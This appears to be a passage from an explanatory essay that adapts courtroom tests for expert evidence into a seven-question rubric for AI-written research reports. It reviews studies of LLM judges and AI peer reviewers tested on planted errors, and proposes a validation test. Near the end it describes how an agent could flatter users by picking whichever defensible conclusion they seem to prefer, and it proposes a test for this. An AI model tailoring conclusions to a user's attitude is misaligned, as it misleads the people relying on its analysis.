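- It should name the verdict it came closest to giving and explain why it rejected it, which forces it to consider what would have changed its mind.
- Developers should test the judge on about 200 matched pairs built around faults that have come to light in published papers.

A judge could quote the four-day-week report's claim that manufacturing productivity "will" rise by "about 8%", and add that a factory study showing such a gain would have changed its verdict. Both steps make the verdict easier to check. But a model can also give a convincing quotation and explanation for a wrong verdict, so only the third remedy measures how often the judge is right.

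### What planted faults reveal

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planting 177 errors, some subtle and some blatant, in 15 astrophysics papers. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, whose reviews had scored well for reasoning, caught 40.7% of them. The best system, which Zubeldia's team built, caught 70.6%. The Stanford system's two results don't contradict each other, because it reads only the first 15 pages of a paper and Chen's group had rated its reviews of machine learning papers. But a reviewer can evidently write good analytical prose and still miss most of the errors in a paper.

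It did worst on misreported citations, catching only 8.9%. Zubeldia's system caught 46.7% of these, probably because it has to open the cited papers. Claude Code, a general-purpose agent, could have opened them too but never did, and caught at most 26.7%. A rubric for AI reports should likewise require the judge to read the sources, not just give it access to them.

In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2025) had a language model edit papers so that the conclusions no longer followed from the results, for example by presenting a correlation as a cause or dropping a condition. Other copies had only harmless changes, such as British spelling. The faulty conclusions had no significant effect on what automatic reviewers wrote. Those reviewers are now old, but the design would suit a test of current judges.

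Matched pairs can mislead if they vary only one thing. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, rewrote 600 research ideas, changing the style in some versions and the substance in others. Four general-purpose models gave the idea with better substance a higher score in only 50.4% of pairs. This isn't quite the same as guessing, because ties counted as failures. Most of the models were also small or old. One specialized reviewing model, given background papers, barely changed its scores when the style changed, so a test that varied only style would have shown almost no bias. But the model never scored the better idea higher, because it gave nearly everything the same score.

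A judge that objects to everything will catch every planted error, so a test also needs clean copies. When Zubeldia's group gave leading systems the astrophysics papers without planted errors, 30% of the systems' objections to the mathematics were false. For machine learning papers, the figure was 67%.

Omissions can be hard to catch because they leave no faulty text to notice. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested AI systems on 100 errors planted in psychology papers. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were omissions, such as a deleted statement that the authors had reported all their measures. A judge may likewise fail to notice that an AI report leaves out a contrary study. Litvak didn't count false alarms, so we can't tell how many of the systems' other comments were wrong.

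### Adding points or requiring every condition

In a total score, strengths can make up for weaknesses. This is reasonable when no single weakness is disqualifying, but it allowed Unigram's other merits to outweigh its failure to detect watermarks. The alternative is to require every condition to be met, as Rule 702 does, so that excellent data can't make up for a badly applied method.

Strict gates can have drawbacks, as an example from medicine shows. Researchers often grade reviews of medical studies with a checklist called AMSTAR 2, which has 16 items, seven of them critical, and no total score. *The Effect of Human Settlement Pedestrian Environment on Gait of Older People* explains that failing one critical item lowers a review's rating to "low", and failing more than one lowers it to "critically low".

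Most reviews do badly under this rule. *The Impact of High-Intensity Interval Training* rated 82 of 134 articles critically low and only five high. Ninety-nine didn't clearly report registering a plan in advance, but only two used unsuitable methods to combine results. In *Probiotics in Irritable Bowel Syndrome*, none of the 27 reviews listed their excluded studies with reasons, so none could rate above low.

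A missing list of excluded studies can be a serious fault. Kantor, the expert in *Davis*, had left out every study that found no link. But other reviewers may have excluded only irrelevant studies and failed to list them, and the gate treats both cases alike. When all 27 reviews fail the same item, a doctor can't use it to decide which of them to trust.

Courts have tried to soften their own pass-or-fail rules, including the rule that one unreliable step excludes an expert. The committee notes in the U.S. Code quote a ruling that judges should assess each step "practically and flexibly". In *Amorgianos v. National R.R. Passenger Corp* (2002), the Second Circuit held that modifying an otherwise reliable method doesn't automatically make an opinion inadmissible. It still upheld the exclusion of experts who blamed paint fumes for a bridge painter's illness. The trial judge had found the estimate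 of the painter's exposure unsound and had given the plaintiffs a chance to recalculate it, but they didn't take it. A strict pass-or-fail rule does less harm if the author can fix the fault and try again, which an AI agent can do quickly.

Points and gates can also work together. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark for AI coding agents, adds up points but treats some failures more severely. Failing a gate reduces the score to zero. Failing a "blocker", a condition the task's author considers essential, limits the score to a cap:

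score = the smaller of the points total and the cap

If the watermark scorecard had treated a high miss rate as a blocker that capped the score at, for example, 60% of full marks, Unigram's score would have fallen from 40 to 36 (0.6 × 60), below the pass mark. It would still have received credit for its documentation and peer review.

Somebody still has to decide which faults deserve a cap. In the four-day-week report, ignoring the factory study probably does, because that study bears directly on the conclusion, while getting the number of nurses slightly wrong probably doesn't, because the conclusion doesn't depend on it.

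## A rubric built from the court tests, applied to an example

*Treat Your AI Like an Opposing Expert* (2026), a blog post from the law firm Faegre Drinker, advises lawyers to evaluate AI output as they would an opposing expert's opinion under Rule 702. Nobody seems to have published a rubric that turns this advice into scores for AI-written reports. The seven questions below are an original, untested attempt at one.

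Existing rubrics for AI reports often don't cover whether the conclusions follow from the evidence. *Evaluation Sheet for Deep Research* (Azime, Belay and Tonja, 2025) has users rate hallucinations, sources and recency from 0 to 5, but includes no question about this. *ReportLogic* (Zhao, Huan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. Three of its eight dimensions, taken from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument, concern the evidence, its link to the conclusion, and the conclusion's qualifications. However, its judges compare the text of two reports without checking the sources.

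### The seven questions

Each question gets a score of 2 (yes), 1 (partly) or 0 (no).

| Question | Origin | What the evaluator quotes | What counts as failure | Premise that would close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit: does the evidence address the question asked? | *Daubert*; Rule 702(a) | The user's question, and what each supporting study measured and in whom | The studies cover another population or outcome, and the author doesn't say so | What the researchers studied can stand in for what the user asked about |
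| Amount: is there enough of it? | *Joiner*; Rule 702(b) | The size and uncertainty of each main finding | Chance, bias or another cause could easily explain the findings, even taken together | Only the claimed effect explains the findings |
| Method: does the author show how they selected and weighed it? | *Davis* | The account of the search, and the reasons some studies count for more | No account, or one that fits the opposite conclusion equally well | A fair search and weighing would favor the same studies |
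| Contrary evidence: does the author answer it with reasons? | *Rutledge* | Each contrary finding and the author's reply | No reply, or an objection that applies equally to the favorable studies | The contrary study has a defect that the favorable ones lack |
| Step: does the author state the step to the conclusion? | *Joiner*; *Kumho* | The sentence linking the evidence to the conclusion | The step needs an unstated premise that a reasonable reader wouldn't grant | Whatever premise the step needs, written out |
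| Strength and scope: do they stay within the evidence? | Rule 702(d); the English checklist; SmoothScore | The conclusion's strongest and broadest words, and the limits of the findings | The conclusion is more certain or more general than the findings | The findings hold outside the conditions studied and rule out a weaker effect |
| Doubts: does each one have support? | Research on added doubts; no court test | Each doubt, and the source passage or unsupported premise behind it | Nothing in the sources or the argument gives rise to the doubt | The limit that the author names applies to this evidence |

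A report that finds no relevant evidence and says so passes on fit, because otherwise an agent would lose points for giving the only honest answer.

For an AI report, the method includes the prompt. *‘Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault’* (Koebler, 2026) describes an expert witness who used ChatGPT to write a report defending 3M in a $61 million lawsuit over an explosion that killed three people. The title's words come from the expert's prompts. A prompt like that fixes the conclusion before the analysis begins, and the finished report may not show this. *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026), a blog post from the litigation software vendor Minerva26, reports a US district judge's ruling that when an expert's team uses AI prompts to pick the documents she reviews, those prompts are part of the basis for her opinions. Nobody in that case had kept a complete record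 of the prompts. An evaluator should ask for the prompts as well as the search record.

### Making the questions specific

Raters can disagree about these questions because each has to set a threshold for words such as "enough". Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RubricAtlas*, had two LLM judges score 989 financial reports written by AI agents. The judges agreed fairly well (0.71 out of 1) on concrete checkpoints, such as whether a report compares a firm with named competitors. On ten general rules about flawed arguments, their median agreement was 0.16. For a rule about the qualifications in sources, one judge flagged 341 items and the other flagged 25, with eight in common. Wang's group suggests that general rules leave too much for the judge to decide. They didn't test this explanation, and one judge also put less effort into the general rules than into the checkpoints.

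General definitions worked better for the people in Zhao's study. Three annotators chose the better of two reports, and their agreement was 0.37 without a rubric, 0.67 with general definitions, and 0.71 when a model turned those definitions into specific questions about the two reports. On the dimension closest to "step", agreement was 0.73 with both the general definitions and the specific questions. However, choosing between two reports is probably easier than finding the faults in one.

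Making a question specific takes little effort. For the four-day-week report, the evaluator can replace the general question about fit with "Did any study cited for the gain measure productivity in factories?" Two readers are unlikely to disagree about the answer.

Requiring a judge to quote the sentence that links the evidence to the conclusion, or write "none found", also makes it harder for the judge to supply a missing premise itself. Zhao and colleagues planted flaws in 300 cases and checked whether LLM judges preferred the flawed version. OpenAI's o3 was especially prone to do so when the flaw was a missing link between evidence and conclusion, and the researchers think it tended to fill in the premise itself. Wang's group has the judge give only a passage number, and a program copies out the text, so the judge can't alter the quotation.

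### Scoring the four-day-week report

The table scores the invented report in its four-sentence version.

| Question | What the evaluator records | Score | Missing premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit | The conclusion is about "manufacturing"; the gain comes from "software firms" | 0 | A factory responds to a shorter week as a software firm does |
| Amount | One figure, which firms "that volunteered" counted themselves | 0 | Other firms would gain as much, and the volunteers counted correctly |
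| Method | None found | 0 | A fair weighing would put the software study ahead of the factory study |
| Contrary evidence | "A factory study found no change in productivity"; no reply found | 0 | The factory study has a defect that the software study lacks |
| Step | None found | 0 | Staff worked as many hours as before, so 8% more output means 8% more per hour |
| Strength and scope | "will", "manufacturing", "about 8%" | 0 | The evidence rules out a zero effect and fixes the size of the gain |
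| Doubts | "that volunteered", a limit taken from the study | 2 | None |

The report passes the doubts test only because it mentions one real limit. The six zeros overlap because the leap from software firms to factories lowers the scores for fit, for step, and for strength and scope. The list of missing premises will therefore be more useful to the author than the number of zeros.

Overlapping questions can still get different answers. Suppose the author had written that factories should respond as software firms do, because both can cut wasted time. The score for the step would rise to 1, because the author would have stated a premise without supporting it. The score for fit would stay at 0, because the evidence would still come from software firms.

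### A conclusion that passes

The author could replace the conclusion with this one:

> The evidence does not show that a four-day week would raise productivity in your factories. Only one of the three studies measured productivity in a factory, so it deserves the most weight, and it found no change. The 40 software firms reported 8% more output, but they had volunteered and measured their output themselves, and a production line may not be able to save time the way an office can. The nurse trial measured only sick leave. A search for other factory trials found none. Trying the shorter week on one production line would give you direct evidence.

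This version scores 2 on every question if the search record supports the sentence about other trials. The author explains why the factory study counts most, and that reason wouldn't fit a conclusion that productivity will rise. The doubt about production lines appears in no source, but it has support because it challenges a premise the original argument needed.

Three studies are enough to support this conclusion because it is so modest. They would not be enough to show that a shorter week makes no difference in factories, because a single study that found no change may have been too small to detect a gain of a few percent. An author who claimed that it makes no difference would again score 0 on amount and on strength and scope.

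### Which questions are gates

A report should fail if it scores 0 on fit, contrary evidence, or strength and scope. If any other score is below 2, the author should revise the report. An evaluator shouldn't add up the seven scores, because strengths elsewhere could hide a fatal fault, as they did in Tamim and Khan's watermark scorecard.

Fit is a gate because a cautious, accurate conclusion can answer the wrong question. If the report's only conclusion were that software firms reported more output, it would stay within its evidence, but the manufacturer might not notice that it didn't cover factories. Contrary evidence is a gate because careful wording doesn't help much if the author has ignored the best study. Strength and scope is the most direct test for an inferential gap.

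Thin evidence and unstated steps do harm mainly by making a conclusion stronger than it should be, and the gate on strength and scope already covers that. Needless doubts waste the reader's time but are less likely to cause a bad decision, unless they cancel a sound conclusion.

The hardest choice is whether to make an explanation of method a gate. The experts in *Davis* lost largely because they hadn't explained how they weighed the studies, so a strict copy of the court test would fail any report that doesn't explain this. But a conclusion can follow from its sources even if the agent never describes its search. If most agents leave the description out, most reports would fail this gate, and it would be as little help as the checklist item that all 27 reviews of probiotics failed. A hospital or a bank might still want the gate, because it could require its own agents to record their methods.

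Extra gates also produce more wrong verdicts. With the 95%-accurate rater from the discussion of *Rutledge*, a sound report would pass three gates about 86% of the time, but seven gates only about 70% of the time.

### A permissible conclusion or the best one

Suppose one good factory trial found a 6% gain and another found a 2% loss. One author might expect a small gain and another might call the effect unclear. Courts accept this kind of disagreement. The National Academies explain that judges shouldn't prefer one valid scientific theory over another, and should admit differing opinions if each meets the reliability standard.

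The seven questions set the same standard. A report passes if its sources permit the conclusion, even if another conclusion would be better. A non-specialist can often judge whether the sources permit a conclusion, but seldom which of two defensible conclusions is better.

The manufacturer wants the best answer. A permissive standard also leaves room for flattery, because an agent could always choose whichever defensible conclusion its user seems to prefer, and nobody could tell from a single report. An evaluator could test for this by asking the same question once as an enthusiastic manager and once as a skeptical one. If the agent reaches different conclusions, it is responding to the manager's attitude and not only to the evidence.

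### Overreach as one score among several

*Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)* (Ahuja, 2026) rates documents that AI models write for investment bankers on seven dimensions, each from 0 to 5. It groups overreach with fabrication, padding and unsupported assumptions in one dimension, "source discipline". The other dimensions include factual accuracy, consistent numbers and usefulness for a decision.

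With equal weights, a document that scored 0 for source discipline and 5 for everything else would average 4.29, above the recommended pass mark of 4.0. Ahuja prevents such a document from passing by also requiring a score of at least 3 on every dimension.

The verdict can then depend on a single point in the source discipline score. The four-day-week report has accurate facts and working citations, so it might do well on most of the other dimensions. Under Ahuja's scale, a judge who thought its unsupported inferences "distort the output" would give it 2 for source discipline, and it would fail. A judge who saw only a "weak inference" would give it 3, and it might pass. Judges do differ by about that much. GPT-5.5's overall scores averaged 0.7 points lower than Claude Sonnet 4.6's for the same documents.

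Gates are also hard to stick to. Claude Opus 4.7's company profiles averaged 4.00 overall but only 2.67 for usefulness, so they should have failed. Ahuja still calls them acceptable to a reviewer, with adjustments.

A single score for source discipline also doesn't show an author what to fix. Repeated padding and repeated unsupported assumptions would both earn a 1, but padding has to be deleted, while an unsupported assumption needs evidence or a weaker claim. But the seven questions don't cover two other things a banker needs to know, which are whether the numbers add up and whether the document leaves out anything the client asked for. They also assume that the sources are real and correctly described, so an evaluator should check the citations first.

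### What a court has and an evaluator lacks

An AI report comes without the help that a judge has in finding a gap. Lockheed's lawyers exposed Kantor's omissions by questioning him under oath. CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* reports on an expert in a multimillion-dollar lawsuit who used ChatGPT to help create his report. Opposing experts point out studies the first expert left out, and an appeals court can notice a reason the trial judge missed, as the Second Circuit did in *Rutledge*.

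An evaluator can, however, have the agent answer the manufacturer's question ten times from scratch, which isn't possible with a witness, who can't forget the case and form a fresh opinion. If the agent predicts a gain in four runs and calls the gain unproven in six, a reader shouldn't put much trust in the first report, whichever conclusion it reached.

LLM judges need the same test. When Wu and colleagues repeated their scoring of individual reports with identical inputs, GPT-5.5 gave the same score 93% of the time and DeepSeek-v4.1-flash 81%. In comparisons of two reports, GPT-5.5 picked a different winner about 6% of the time when the researchers reversed the order. But repeated runs measure only consistency, so they can't reveal a mistake that an agent makes every time, such as ignoring the factory study in all ten runs.

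Evaluators can also plant a gap in a sound report by breaking one step in its argument, then check whether an LLM judge detects it. Courts can't run this test, and a judge seldom learns whether an opinion she admitted was unsound, because a lawsuit has no answer key. Wu's group did something similar with 40 reports, making them worse mostly by changing the analysis, the qualifications or the writing. None of the four scoring methods they compared rated more than 20 of these versions as worse. Their own method rated 19 as worse, although it rated 32 of 40 improved versions as better.

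Several raters, with an extra one to settle their disagreements, can partly replace opposing experts and appeals. But raters who share a blind spot won't correct each other, whereas an opposing lawyer has a reason to look for what everyone else missed. Telling one rater to attack the conclusion, as SmoothScore does with its skeptic agent, is closer to having an opposing lawyer. Appeals courts also write down their reasons, which later judges follow. Evaluators could likewise keep a file of settled disputes, for example about when volunteer firms can represent other firms.

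### A validation test

A test of the seven questions could start with 50 reports whose conclusions two subject specialists have checked against the sources and accepted. Researchers would use ten to adjust the wording of the questions and the other 40 for the test. Wu's group used the same reports to set the cutoffs for its scoring methods and to test those methods, which tends to make results look better than they are.

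The researchers would then prepare nine versions of each of the 40 reports: the original, one with harmless padding, and seven that each contain a single planted fault.

| Question | Planted fault |
|---|---|
| Fit | Replace the main study with one of a different population |
| Amount | Shrink the main study from hundreds of people to a dozen |
| Method | Delete the account of the search and the weighing |
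| Contrary evidence | Delete the reason for discounting a contrary study |
| Step | Delete the sentence that links the evidence to the conclusion |
| Strength and scope | Change "may" to "will", or drop a condition |
| Doubts | Add a limit that neither the sources nor the argument supports |

For the first two faults, the researchers would also have to alter the judge's copy of the source. Otherwise a judge could catch the change by seeing that the report misstates the source, without noticing the gap.

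This produces 360 versions. Three LLM judges from different developers would score each version twice. Eighteen people would each read 40 versions, one of each report, so that two people read each version. At half an hour per version, the reading would take 360 hours in total.

Reasonable targets for an LLM judge would be to:

- lower the score on the right question for at least 32 of the 40 versions with each planted fault;
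- fail no more than 8 of the 80 sound versions;
- reach an agreement of at least 0.6 with the human readers on each question;
- give the same verdict in both runs at least 90% of the time.

These numbers are judgment calls. A judge that caught 32 of 40 faults would have a true detection rate of roughly 65% to 90%, so the test is large enough to tell a useful judge from one that misses half the faults, but too small to rank two good ones.

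False alarms need their own limit because most conclusions may be sound. Suppose a quarter of an agent's conclusions have a real gap, which is about the share that SmoothScore flagged for the best systems. If a judge checked 1,000 conclusions, caught 80% of the gaps and wrongly flagged 10% of the sound conclusions, it would raise 200 correct flags and 75 false ones, so 73% of its flags would be correct. If it wrongly flagged 30% of the sound conclusions, fewer than half of its flags would be correct.

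The first target specifies the *right* question because a judge might lower all seven scores whenever a report seems weak. Wang and colleagues found that judges can be more precise. When the researchers deleted the passages that answered one question in a report, the average score on that question fell from 0.64 to 0.21 with one judge and from 0.57 to 0.19 with the other, while scores on unrelated questions hardly changed.

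The padded versions are there because the evidence on length conflicts. Zhao's group found that making a report longer without improving its argument was the most reliable way to get a more favorable judgment. Wang's group added 40% irrelevant text to reports and detected no increase in their scores.

*FinProBench* (2026), a benchmark for financial AI agents, already runs simpler checks on its rubrics. It applies each rubric to documents known to differ in quality, and it has two independent evaluators score the same document.

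Planted faults are more clear-cut than real ones, so the researchers should add some unedited agent reports that specialists have examined for gaps. They should also test how the scores affect readers. One group of managers could receive only the reports, and another the same reports with their scores. If the second group checked less and acted on more unsupported conclusions, the rubric would be harmful even if every score were correct.
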